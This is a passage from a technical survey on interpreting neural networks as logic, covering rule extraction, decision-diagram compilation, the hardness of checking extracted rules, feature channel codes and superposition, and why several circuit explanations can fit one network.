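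Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way to explain a network's internal logic, though useful for parts of it. Their test was lenient in that each rule received the true values from the layer below, whereas errors would accumulate in a full chain of rules from pixels to answer. But they searched only M-of-N rules, and only in order of weight, so a more flexible search might do better.

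### Compiling a network into a decision diagram

If every unit outputs only 0 or 1, extraction can be exact. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) compiles networks of threshold units with binary inputs into decision diagrams. One kind, the ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), is like a decision tree that tests the inputs in a fixed order, except that branches can merge when the rest of the calculation is the same.

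One of their examples is a unit that returns 1 when 1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C is at least 0.52. Either A or B is enough if C is 0, but the unit needs both if C is 1. This is the rule "2 of {A, B, NOT C}". A diagram can test C first and then A. Two of the four resulting paths determine the answer, and the other two depend only on B, so they share one node. The diagram needs four nodes: one for C, two for A and one for B.

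Merging saves much more on larger units. For "at least 10 of 20", the nodes of a diagram need to record only the number of ones read so far. The diagram needs 110 nodes, whereas the shortest DNF has 184,756 terms. The same method works for any unit with whole-number weights, because only the running total matters. Shi and colleagues give a bound on the diagram's size that grows with n × W, where n is the number of inputs and W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and threshold. For arbitrary real weights, their bound grows as 2^(n/2). Real weights can be rounded to a few digits and rescaled to whole numbers, but each extra digit multiplies W by about ten.

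To compile a whole network, Shi and colleagues convert each unit into a small circuit, wire the circuits together, and combine them step by step into a sentential decision diagram (SDD), which is more general than an OBDD and can be exponentially smaller. Each step is fast relative to the size of the diagrams it combines, but the diagrams can grow at every step, so the final one may be enormous.

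Once the diagram exists, many questions are quick to answer, such as how many input combinations produce a 1, which input variables never affect the output, and what smallest set of input values fixes the output regardless of the rest.

Shi and colleagues' main test used black-and-white images of handwritten digits, each with 256 pixels (16 × 16). As described, the small network had a grid of 49 units, then a grid of nine, then one output unit. They trained it with sigmoid units and afterwards replaced these with threshold units, so the diagrams exactly represent the converted networks. The table gives the diagrams' sizes.

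| Digits to tell apart | Test accuracy | Nodes in the SDD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 |
| 1 and 2, first network | 98.18% | 1,298 |
| 1 and 2, second network | 96.93% | 203 |

Earlier work by Choi and others in 2019 handled only dozens of inputs. Few people could read a diagram of 5,900 nodes from end to end, but querying it can be revealing. For one image of a 0, three white pixels were enough to guarantee that the network classified it as a 0, whatever the other 253 pixels were. Shi and colleagues set those other pixels to make the image look like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0.

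The two networks for telling 1 from 2 differed only in their random starting weights, and their accuracies were close. But over all 2^256 possible images, it took an average of 11.77 pixel flips to change the first network's answer and 3.62 to change the second's. A test set could not have given these averages exactly. However, almost all of those images look like noise, and on real test images the gap was smaller, with averages of 4.47 flips for the first network and 2.61 for the second.

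*BDD4BNN* (2021) continued this work by using decision diagrams to analyse binarized networks, whose weights and unit outputs are mostly limited to −1 and +1. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) builds diagrams for threshold units to verify networks. In *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables*, Benamira, Guérand and colleagues instead designed a network from which they could extract a complete set of necessary and sufficient rules.

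### How hard extraction and checking are

Theorists have asked whether any fast method could work for all networks. Their results assume that P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists believe. This assumption implies that no polynomial-time method solves the satisfiability problem. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would also give one for satisfiability.

*On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) is an early work on extracting minimal rules. Extracting the smallest DNF is NP-hard, because a fast extractor that worked on every network could be used to decide satisfiability. Any logical formula can be converted quickly into a network of threshold units. If the formula is never true, the network always outputs 0 and its smallest DNF has no terms. If the formula is sometimes true, the DNF has at least one term. Parity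 adds a separate difficulty, because its smallest DNF takes exponentially long to write down.

Checking a rule that someone already has is also hard in general. A rule here has the form "if the input satisfies this condition, the output satisfies that one", and it must hold for every input. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) proves that checking is co-NP-complete for several kinds of rule, including M-of-N rules. A single counterexample is therefore enough to refute a false rule, but no polynomial-time method can decide every case unless P = NP.

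Wurm's theorems cover two kinds of network, and the source of the difficulty differs between their proofs. For ReLU networks with real-valued inputs, Wurm encodes a formula in the network and checks the simple rule that the output is below 1 whenever all inputs lie between 0 and 1. This rule holds exactly when the formula is never true, so the difficulty comes from the network rather than the rule.

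Boolean networks are built from threshold units with weights and biases of −1, 0 or 1. The proof that ordinary logical rules are hard to check on these networks puts the formula being tested for satisfiability in the rule itself. The rule is "if the formula is true, then something impossible follows", which holds only when the formula is never true. The network doesn't affect the answer and could be a single unit, so the proof shows only that a rule can be hard to check because its condition is complicated. Simple rules are also hard to check on Boolean networks, because deciding whether a network ever outputs 1 is itself the satisfiability problem.

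Wurm also proves that, over real-valued inputs, no finite set of such rules can determine a ReLU network's function exactly unless the function is constant, because the network would still satisfy every rule after a small enough change. This limit doesn't apply to Boolean inputs, where a truth table is a finite set of rules that specifies the function completely.

In 1995 Thrun introduced validity interval analysis, which propagates rule-like constraints through a network. Craven and Shavlik note that Thrun had described how to use it to check whether an M-of-N rule is consistent with a network. This attempt to verify extracted rules predates Wurm's, although Wurm knew of no earlier one.

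An extracted formula can be as hard to analyze as the network it came from. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) examines nine tasks, such as counting the inputs that give a certain answer or finding the smallest change to an input that reverses its answer. All nine can be solved efficiently for decision trees but are NP-hard for both DNF formulas and MLPs made of threshold units. Converting a network into a decision tree or decision diagram can make these tasks easy, but the result may be exponentially large.

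### What hardness means for one trained network

These theorems rule out a method that is fast on every network, but they do not show that any particular trained network is hard. If a network has ten binary inputs, running it on all 1,024 possible inputs settles whether a rule holds, whatever its weights. Listing every case is infeasible with 256 inputs, yet Shi and colleagues compiled their digit networks of that size exactly. The hardness proofs use networks built to encode difficult formulas, and a network trained on digits may have much simpler logic.

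However, a modest change in the precision of the weights can decide whether exact compilation is practical. Shi and colleagues also tried to compile single units with 256 inputs, trained to tell 0 from 1. With weights rounded to two digits, the units kept 98.6% accuracy and compiled without trouble, but with five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory. Nobody has a general way to predict from the weights how large a diagram will be.

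Hardness also applies only to exact claims, such as "this rule never fails", not to estimates. If a rule agrees with a network on 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, one can be about 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than one input in a thousand, whatever the size of the network. That is enough for many purposes, but for a network with 256 binary variables, one in a thousand could still mean more than 10^74 exceptions. The estimate also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the sample.

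## The view that the logic is coded in the weights and can be decoded

The extraction methods above describe one unit at a time, or ignore the units and query the whole network. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) look at several units together. They argue that a trained network stores each part of a formula as a pattern of positive and negative weights spread over a group of hidden units. Someone who knows which patterns to look for can then read the formula off the weights without running the network.

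This theory is called feature channel coding. A feature is a logical part of the formula, such as one AND, and its channel is the group of units that carry it. The inputs to the AND have matching patterns of weights into that group, and the shared pattern is the feature's code. The size of a weight matters little. Red Hat's *How neural networks might actually think* (2025), a plain-language account from the company where Alistarh and Shavit work, explains that the patterns concern only whether each weight is positive, negative or zero.

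### Clauses that share units

A small hand-built network shows how a group of units can be readable when no single unit is. Take twelve inputs in six pairs, from a1 and a2 to f1 and f2, and a function that returns 1 when both members of some pair are 1. This is an OR of six ANDs, which the literature on these codes calls clauses. The DNF recipe would use six hidden units. Four are enough, with a restriction explained below, if each clause gets a different pair of units:

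| Clause | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 AND a2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b1 AND b2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c1 AND c2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| d1 AND d2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| e1 AND e2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f1 AND f2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each entry is the weight from both inputs of the clause into that unit. Every hidden unit is a ReLU with bias −1, and the network returns 1 if the four hidden values add up to at least 1.5.

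When only a1 and a2 are 1, units 1 and 2 each receive 2 and output 1, so the total is 2 and the network returns 1. When only a1 and b1 are 1, only unit 1 receives 2, so the total is 1 and the network correctly returns 0. When only a1 and f1 are 1, the total is 0.

Unit 1 takes part in three clauses and reacts to any two of its six inputs. It is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. The layer is in superposition, meaning that it represents more features (six clauses) than it has dimensions (four units). A layer can have polysemantic units without superposition, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, though people often treat the two terms as equivalent. For example, if one unit holds f + g and another holds f − g, both units respond to both features, but there are only two features on two units, and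 a later layer can recover each feature exactly.

The four-unit network saves units but gives wrong answers on some inputs. If a1, b1 and d1 are all 1, units 1, 2 and 3 each receive 2. The total is 3, and the network returns 1 although no pair is complete. Researchers call such stray signals interference. The network is right on all 79 inputs that have at most two 1s, but not on all 4,096 rows of the truth table. For this reason, most theory about superposition assumes sparse inputs, in which only a few bits are 1.

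No unit in this network has BNR, because each can output any whole number from 0 to 5. The test that Li and colleagues used would therefore give the network a score of zero, even though its logic is plain from the table.

### A trained network with sixteen inputs

In their main worked example, Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden ReLU units on an OR of eight two-variable ANDs. For one of these clauses, x3 AND x11, both inputs have positive weights into hidden units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and that set of six is the clause's code. If the other codes are about as long, the average unit takes part in three clauses.

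When x3 and x11 are both 1, each of the six units receives two positive contributions and all six raise the output. The input x4 belongs to a different clause, whose code shares only some of these units. When x3 and x4 are both 1, only the shared units receive two positive contributions, so the output gets a weaker signal. Similarly, in the hand-built network a complete pair gives a total of 2 and a mixed pair gives at most 1.

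Some hidden units have negative output weights, so they lower the output when they are on. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, describe these units as having one positive input weight and three negative ones when clauses have four variables. The two-variable version has one of each. For example, a unit with weight +1 on x3 and −1 on x11 is on when x3 is 1 and x11 is 0, so it offsets some of the interference that x3 causes without its partner. When both are 1, the weights cancel and the unit stays off, so it does not lower the output for a satisfied clause. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, also describe these units as a corrective mechanism against variables that belong to no satisfied clause.

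### Reading the formula from the columns

If the two inputs of a clause share a code, their weights should look alike. Adler and colleagues turn this into a simple decoder:

1. Write the first-layer weights as a table with one column per input and one row per hidden unit.
2. Replace every weight with its absolute value.
3. Compute the correlation between every two columns (120 correlations for 16 inputs).
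4. Pair each input with the one whose column matches its own best, and read each pair as an AND.

In the hand-built network, the column for a1 is (1, 1, 0, 0). Its correlation is 1 with a2, 0 with b1 and −1 with f1, so the decoder finds the right partner.

The second step handles units with negative output weights. Suppose two partners have columns (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 0, 0, −1, 1), where the last two rows are such units. Their correlation is −0.2, which would hide the match, but their absolute values are identical.

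On networks trained by gradient descent, the decoder recovered the formula more successfully with more training data. This fits the idea that the codes form as the network learns the function. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that Adler and colleagues also found that the appearance of codes during training closely tracked improvements in performance.

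The decoder always returns an answer, even for random weights, because every column has a best match. A fully correct answer is still strong evidence that the logic is coded in the weights. Sixteen inputs can be split into eight pairs in 2,027,025 ways, so the decoder is very unlikely to find the right pairing by chance.

However, pairing the inputs correctly is not enough to recover the formula. A network can compute an OR of eight XORs with two hidden units per pair of inputs, such as ReLU(x3 − x11) and ReLU(x11 − x3). The absolute values of the two columns in a pair are again identical, so the decoder would return x3 AND x11 where the network computes x3 XOR x11. The absolute values show which inputs belong together, but identifying the operation requires either the signs, biases and output weights or prior knowledge of the operation. Adler and colleagues had that knowledge because they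 had trained on an OR of two-variable ANDs. The decoder also assumes that each input has exactly one partner, so it cannot handle a variable that appears in two clauses.

Adler and colleagues describe a case in which the network learned a known formula in an unexpected form, the De Morgan form. De Morgan's laws exchange AND and OR by adding negations, so x1 AND x2 becomes NOT (NOT x1 OR NOT x2). The function is the same, but a reader has to look for different codes.

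### How many clauses fit

If clauses share hidden units, adding more clauses should eventually overcrowd them. To find out when this happens, Adler and colleagues trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden units on formulas of 2 to 64 clauses, each with four variables. With more than eight clauses, some variables have to appear more than once, and with 64, each variable appears in eight clauses on average. Errors began to appear when the number of clauses reached the number of hidden units.

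Adler and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. A fixed number of units can hold only a limited number of codes that overlap little. Suppose, for illustration, that every code uses six of sixteen units and that two codes may share at most two units. Each code contains 20 different triples of units, and no triple can belong to two codes. Sixteen units have 560 triples, so at most 28 codes fit. With more codes, some must share three or more units, and interference grows.

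*Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, a version of the work listed for the ICLR machine-learning conference, says that the method can quantify exactly how a network's size limits the set of features it can compute with low error. The experiment supports a limit of this kind, but it does not show that shared codes reduce the number of hidden units needed. The DNF recipe gives each clause its own hidden unit and has no interference, so trained networks that start making errors at one clause per unit do no better than the recipe.

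Kong and colleagues, who include all three people who proposed the original theory, found an even clearer shortfall. They trained a network with eight hidden units on an OR of eight four-variable clauses that share no variables. It reached 78.7% accuracy, and its weights showed clear codes for only four of the clauses. The DNF recipe would compute this function perfectly with the same eight units, so the network had enough capacity, but training did not produce a perfect solution.

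They then split each unit into two, gave each new unit half of the inputs, and continued training. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when the split kept the variables of each clause together, and to 88.7% when it divided the inputs at random. Because the number of non-zero weights stayed the same, the comparison supports the view that interference between clauses was limiting the original network's accuracy. The first split requires knowing the clauses beforehand, but even the random one reduces the number of clauses that share a unit.

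### What shared codes could achieve

In theory, shared codes can be far more efficient than one unit per clause. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study a layer that must make the AND of every pair of inputs available at once. With m inputs there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 for a thousand inputs. They assume that at most s inputs are 1 at a time, and that s stays fixed as m grows.

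Their construction resembles the four-unit network, but with random codes in place of chosen ones. Each hidden unit connects to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it turns on when at least two of its inputs are 1. The AND of two inputs can be read off from the average of all the units that connect to both. If both inputs are 1, all these units are on. If only one is 1, a unit is on only when it also connects to another active input, and if neither is 1, only when it connects to at least two other active inputs. With sparse inputs, few units meet these conditions, so the average stays close to 0.

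Their abstract puts the cost at about m^(2/3) units, or 100 for a thousand inputs if one ignores logarithmic factors. The theorems in the paper separate three cases:

| Task | Units needed, ignoring logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| All pairwise ANDs of plain input bits | constant (only a power of log m) |
| All pairwise ANDs, when the inputs are themselves in superposition | √m |
| Each layer of a deep, sparse circuit m gates wide | m^(2/3) |

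In the third case, the network needs extra layers to clean up the signal, because errors would otherwise build up from layer to layer.

The logarithmic factors are too large to ignore in practice. For plain inputs, the number of units grows as the eighth power of log m, divided by the square of the permitted error. Shi and colleagues calculate in their survey that the eighth power is about 2.5 × 10^10 for a million inputs, using logarithms to base 2. With a permitted error of 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 × 10^12 units, five times as many as one unit per pair of inputs. The theorem describes what happens as m grows without limit and gives little information about networks of ordinary size.

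*Computation in superposition*, a forum post, describes a hand-built network that uses binary codes to recognise 64 pairs of first and last names with 12 units. The number of units grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

According to the survey, Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that computing new features takes far more room than storing them. If a network design must be able to compute any ordering of a list of n ANDs by changing only its weights, it needs a different setting of the weights for each of the n! orderings. The weights must therefore hold at least log2(n!) bits, which is about 296 bits for 64 ANDs and grows as n log n. A layer w units wide has about w² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, such a design with a fixed number of layers can compute at most about w²/log w ANDs. The same layer could store exponentially many features, provided that few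 are active at once. The limit applies to a design that must handle every ordering, and a single convenient function may need much less room.

*The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that when k features are active in a layer with d dimensions, a readout of one feature picks up interference of order √(k/d). Halving the interference therefore takes four times as many dimensions.

These proofs do not establish what gradient descent will find. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a small model on the all-pairs AND task and reports dense circuits, whereas the construction of Hänni and colleagues connects each unit to only a small share of the inputs. The outcome also depends on the training objective. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) studies a related task on real-valued inputs, in which 50 hidden units must apply ReLU separately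 to each of 100 sparse features. According to the survey, training on squared error produced a network that handled half the features and dropped the rest. Training on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more, produced shared codes in which each feature used 5 to 7 units and each unit handled 10 to 12 features.

### Whether the network uses the codes

A pattern can be present in a network's weights without contributing to its output. Hänni and colleagues prove that a suitable readout can compute the AND of any two inputs from a wide enough layer of random, untrained ReLU units. For x3 AND x11, the readout adds the units whose weights from x3 and x11 have the same sign and subtracts those whose weights have opposite signs. The weight signs are enough to extract x3 AND x11 even though the network never learned it. Hänni and colleagues warn that finding a concept in a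 network's hidden values is weak evidence that the network uses it.

This result does not directly undermine Adler and colleagues' decoder. The decoder searches for pairs of columns that are unusually alike, and in a random network the columns for x3 and x11 would be no more alike than any other two. But a code must still be tested for its effect on the output, which the decoder alone does not do.

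The L⁴ study ran such a test by moving the hidden values that one feature produced to the units in another feature's code. For every pair of features with codes of equal length, the strongest output was then the second feature. Which feature was strongest depended on which units were on and hardly at all on their exact values.

Kodama and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence, from erasing part of what a network has learned. They trained two-layer networks on DNF formulas and then used three existing methods to erase one clause, until the network no longer recognised it at all. Two of the methods adjust the trained weights. Gradient ascent trains the network to increase its error on examples of the clause, and the task-vector method subtracts the change in weights that extra training on the clause would cause. After either method, the weights that had encoded the clause pointed in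 almost the same direction as before, with an average cosine distance below 0.02 (0 means the same direction and 1 means at right angles). The third method instead trains a new network to imitate the old one on the remaining clauses, which gave a distance of about 1.

Networks often regained the erased clause after further training on formulas without shared variables. The table shows how many regained it, defined as recognising at least 80% of its examples within 60 rounds of that training.

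| Erasure method | After training on the other clauses only | After training on all clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 100% |
| Task vector | 83% | 100% |
| New network | 0% | 0% |

The networks whose codes survived could recover the clause without seeing any examples of it. The erased networks' weights showed that the clause was still there, which testing them on examples of it would not have revealed. This is a good argument for reading weights. But the comparison required knowing where the clause had been and what the original weights were, so it did not test whether an unknown formula can be decoded. The distance of about 1 for the new networks is unsurprising, since they learned their weights separately.

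### Beyond plain inputs and one hidden layer

Decoding is easiest when each column of the weight table belongs to a single input bit. In a deeper network, a layer receives mixtures of features from the layer before. Bebchuk and Shavit imitate this by passing the input bits through an embedding matrix before the hidden layer. The hidden layer's own weights then have no visible structure. Multiplying them by the embedding matrix gives the total effect of each original bit on each hidden unit, and the codes reappear in that product.

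Because each entry in the product is a sum over many weights, a single weight means little on its own. In one network with 97.8% accuracy, keeping only the largest quarter of the hidden layer's weights removed many of the codes and cut accuracy to 72.5%. Bebchuk and Shavit then reset those weights to their starting values and trained them again. The retrained network reached 96.3% accuracy with a largely different collection of codes for the same formula.

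Undoing the embedding is easy for someone who knows the matrix, but in an ordinary network they would first have to estimate it. Bebchuk and Shavit mention sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to split hidden values into separate features. But one attraction of the original method was that it needed only the weights.

Most of Adler and colleagues' results concern networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, they provide a general framework and some small tests. Bebchuk and Shavit also acknowledge the limits of the later work, which they compare to curing cancer in mice. They say they can probably explain small networks that compute Boolean formulas. Kong and colleagues found that splitting units also improves image classifiers, but they had no true list of features to check against, and their attempt to group related inputs worked about as well as random splitting.

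Superposition also makes the weights of large models hard to read, because a reader has to separate two kinds of weights. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, calls them "real weights", which carry out a computation, and "interference weights", which exist only because features share space. The series suggests that analysing a whole model through its weights may depend on whether the interference weights can safely be ignored. It says they probably can, but that this is far from certain.

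## Whether a trained network has one logic to recover

Extraction and decoding both seem to assume that a trained network follows one logic, which a good enough method would find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on MLPs small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. They found many explanations of the same network that scored perfectly but often contradicted each other. In statistical terms, the explanations are not identifiable, because more than one fits the evidence.

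The rival explanations all reproduce the network's outputs, so a reader who only wants a formula with the right truth table doesn't need to choose between them. The choice matters for the stronger claim that parts of a formula correspond to parts of the network.

### Counting the rivals

Méloux and colleagues used two search strategies. "Where-then-what" starts from the network and looks for a subcircuit, a subset of the units and connections that can do the task alone. (Interpretability researchers usually call this a "circuit", though its units need not be logic gates.) Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the subcircuit and the full network give different answers, so a perfect subcircuit has an error of 0. The researcher then chooses cut-offs that turn each unit's values into bits, and picks a gate for each unit. This mapping is consistent if, on every input, each unit's bit equals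 its gate's output for the bits that feed it.

"What-then-where" starts from an algorithm, such as one particular formula for XOR, and searches the network for units that could hold each intermediate result. To test a mapping, the researcher runs the network on one input, overwrites the chosen units with the values they take on another input, and makes the same swap in the formula. Accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the formula agree. A mapping is perfect if its accuracy is 100%, and minimal if it includes no unnecessary units.

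In one small network trained on XOR, where-then-what found 85 perfect subcircuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent gate interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. What-then-where found 159 perfect minimal mappings from only two candidate algorithms. By the same paper's count, XOR has 56 formulas of depth 3, so testing more candidates could have produced more mappings.

Wider networks had more explanations. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 with what-then-where. It fell when one network had to learn several gates at once, perhaps because this left less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits in part of a larger network that classifies handwritten digits. Untrained networks also had several explanations, so a good score does not show that a network learned the logic during training.

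*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports similar experiments on small MLPs. Wider layers again had more equivalent circuits, and simpler tasks led to more redundancy. Training methods that make a network sparser correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

### One XOR network, two readings

Two hidden units are enough to show how rival readings of a network arise. Let A = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) and B = ReLU(1.5 − x1 − x2), and let the output be 3 − 2·A − 2·B. The last two columns show the bits for A and B under two cut-offs.

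| x1 | x2 | A | B | Output | Bits, cut-off 0.25 | Bits, cut-off 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.25, A computes x1 OR x2, B computes NOT (x1 AND x2), and the output is A AND B. With a cut-off of 1, A computes x1 AND x2, B computes NOT (x1 OR x2), and the output is A NOR B, which is 1 only when A and B are both 0. Both readings are correct on all four rows, and their formulas are equivalent by De Morgan's laws. But they assign different functions to the units, so A detects whether at least one input is 1 in the first reading and whether both are 1 in the second.

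The consistency test excludes some readings. If the cut-off is 0.25 for A and 1 for B, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1) both give the bits 1, 0. The network's output differs between these inputs, so no gate can compute that output from these bits.

Méloux and colleagues describe a similar case in a trained network. One of its units computes the XNOR of the two inputs, which is 1 when they are equal, if the cut-off is 0.151, and their AND if the cut-off is 0.397.

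Even with fixed cut-offs, more than one gate can fit. In the example, A and B are never both 1 when the cut-off is 1. NOR and XNOR differ only when both are 1, so either could be the output gate. Each combination of bits that never occurs doubles the number of gates that fit. A unit fed by three others has eight possible combinations, but a two-bit task has only four inputs, so at least four combinations never occur and at least 16 gates fit.

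The average of 535.8 is less alarming than it looks because Méloux and colleagues list gates of this kind as separate interpretations, and some of those interpretations differ only in situations that no input produces. The difference between "at least one" and "both" is more serious.

### Whether a useful explanation is enough

One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique. On this pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control the network, and several explanations can do so equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) adopts this view and treats an explanation as a statistical estimate. It recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, report its uncertainty, and compare it with what the same method finds in a randomised network.

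Whether this reply is adequate depends on the question. The two readings of the XOR network make the same predictions for every ordinary input, but not for edits. Suppose someone runs the network on (0, 1) and changes A from 0.5 to 0. The first reading then has bits 0 and 1, so its AND gate gives 0. The second has bits 0 and 0, so its NOR gate gives 1. The real output rises to 2, which counts as 1 if the output's cut-off is 0.5, so only the second reading predicts the result correctly.

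Both output weights are negative, which explains the result. Raising A or B can only lower the output, which fits NOR but not AND. In this case the signs of the weights, on which the decoding approach also relies, determine which gate fits when the truth table does not.

### Whether stricter tests remove the rivals

The same example supports a different reply, that researchers should hold explanations to a stricter standard. A and B each take three values, and the NOR reading predicts the output correctly for all nine combinations. Swapping internal states therefore rules out both the AND reading and the XNOR gate.

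*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why an explanation of a network may not be unique. If the evidence is too thin to choose between explanations, researchers can restrict the kinds they allow, for instance to only the smallest. If the network itself contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient, they need more targeted interventions. In the paper's example, A and B both copy an input X, and Y is A OR B. On ordinary inputs, "Y copies A" and "Y copies B" are both correct and equally small. When X is 0, forcing A to 1 turns Y on and refutes "Y copies B", while forcing B to 1 refutes "Y copies A". If such interventions aren't possible, the paper recommends reporting all the equivalent explanations.

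Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a demanding set of tests in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to decide whether a formula can be true. Each formula was an AND of ten clauses over at most five variables, and each clause was an OR of two literals. The network reached 99.76% accuracy. They interpreted its first layer as parsing the clauses and its second as trying different settings of the variables.

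They propose four axioms for judging such an interpretation:

| Part of the network | Compare the internal values | Replace the part and compare the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from the input up to a given step | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |
| One step alone | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |

Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a stated distribution, for a stated division of the network into steps. The prefix axioms catch errors that build up from one step to the next, which the layer-by-layer test of Odense and d'Avila Garcez does not.

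Both readings of the XOR network satisfy the two equivalence axioms perfectly. The replaceability axioms also require a way to turn bits back into unit values. If each bit must become a value on its own side of the cut-off, the NOR reading passes, but the AND reading fails on at least one of the four inputs, again because the output weights are negative. These axioms are therefore stricter than circuit error and consistent mapping. However, Palumbo and colleagues describe them as necessary and perhaps not sufficient, and they do not guarantee that only one interpretation will pass.

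Swap tests also have weaknesses. All 159 mappings in the XOR experiment had passed one. The results also depend on how freely a researcher may translate between hidden values and the variables of an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if any reversible translation is allowed. Its experiments reached 100% accuracy under swaps on language models with random weights, even though an untrained model cannot do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to".

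Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the problem can arise even when only linear translations are allowed. They imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is plural, and add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. A linear translation can combine this neuron with the direction in the hidden values that controls the verb. Swapping the combined variable then changes the verb according to gender, so the model appears to follow a rule that it never uses. They found such cases in trained language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. A faithful explanation must therefore pass a swap test, but passing doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

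In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) address the easier problem of determining whether two networks share an interpretation, without saying what it is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour. They treat the two networks as equivalent if a network's hidden values are no more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network.

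The method was tested on six hand-built ways to check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, with 100 transformers for each. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, pairs of networks that used different sorting methods scored an average of 0.43, while a sorting network paired with a counting network scored 0.01. The method therefore clearly separates broad families of algorithm. But it requires knowing which parts of a network don't matter, and finding those parts means finding a circuit, which may not be unique either.

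### Whether larger networks differ

Tiny networks may also mislead, because a two-bit task has only four inputs, which give little evidence for ruling out explanations. But the number of explanations grew with network width, and recent studies have found rival circuits in language models, though all in models far smaller than today's leading ones.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions that take two steps to answer, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a simpler question about the film's main character made the model prefer Simba. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among cases where copying all 12 changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a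 third. Such pairs of subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the link with confidence is tentative.

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using words of different frequencies. The circuits looked specialised by frequency, but connections found with common words also helped with rare words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests detected a difference in small transformers that had learned two separate rules. They conclude that a search finds one of a set of interchangeable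 circuits.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the settings of the search instead of the words, and its results are less favourable than those of Méloux and colleagues. Using options from published software, Mahale ran thousands of searches on the small language model GPT-2 for the task with John and Mary, and had a program turn each circuit into a short statement about its size and location. Two statements differed 73.2% of the time. The most common one placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and their behaviour agreed hardly more often than chance.

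These results conflict less than they seem to. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method throughout, whereas Mahale combined many. About a third of Mahale's circuits also had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits that small may perform little of the task. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and recorded only their location, the statements differed much less often, but the remaining 27% would still be a problem for anyone who needed a single answer.

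### What explicit gates settle

If every unit is a logic gate, much of the ambiguity disappears. A gate's output is already a bit, so it needs no cut-off. The type of each gate is part of the network's description, so a reader can identify a NOR gate even if its two inputs are never both 1. The wiring diagram shows the one circuit the network implements.

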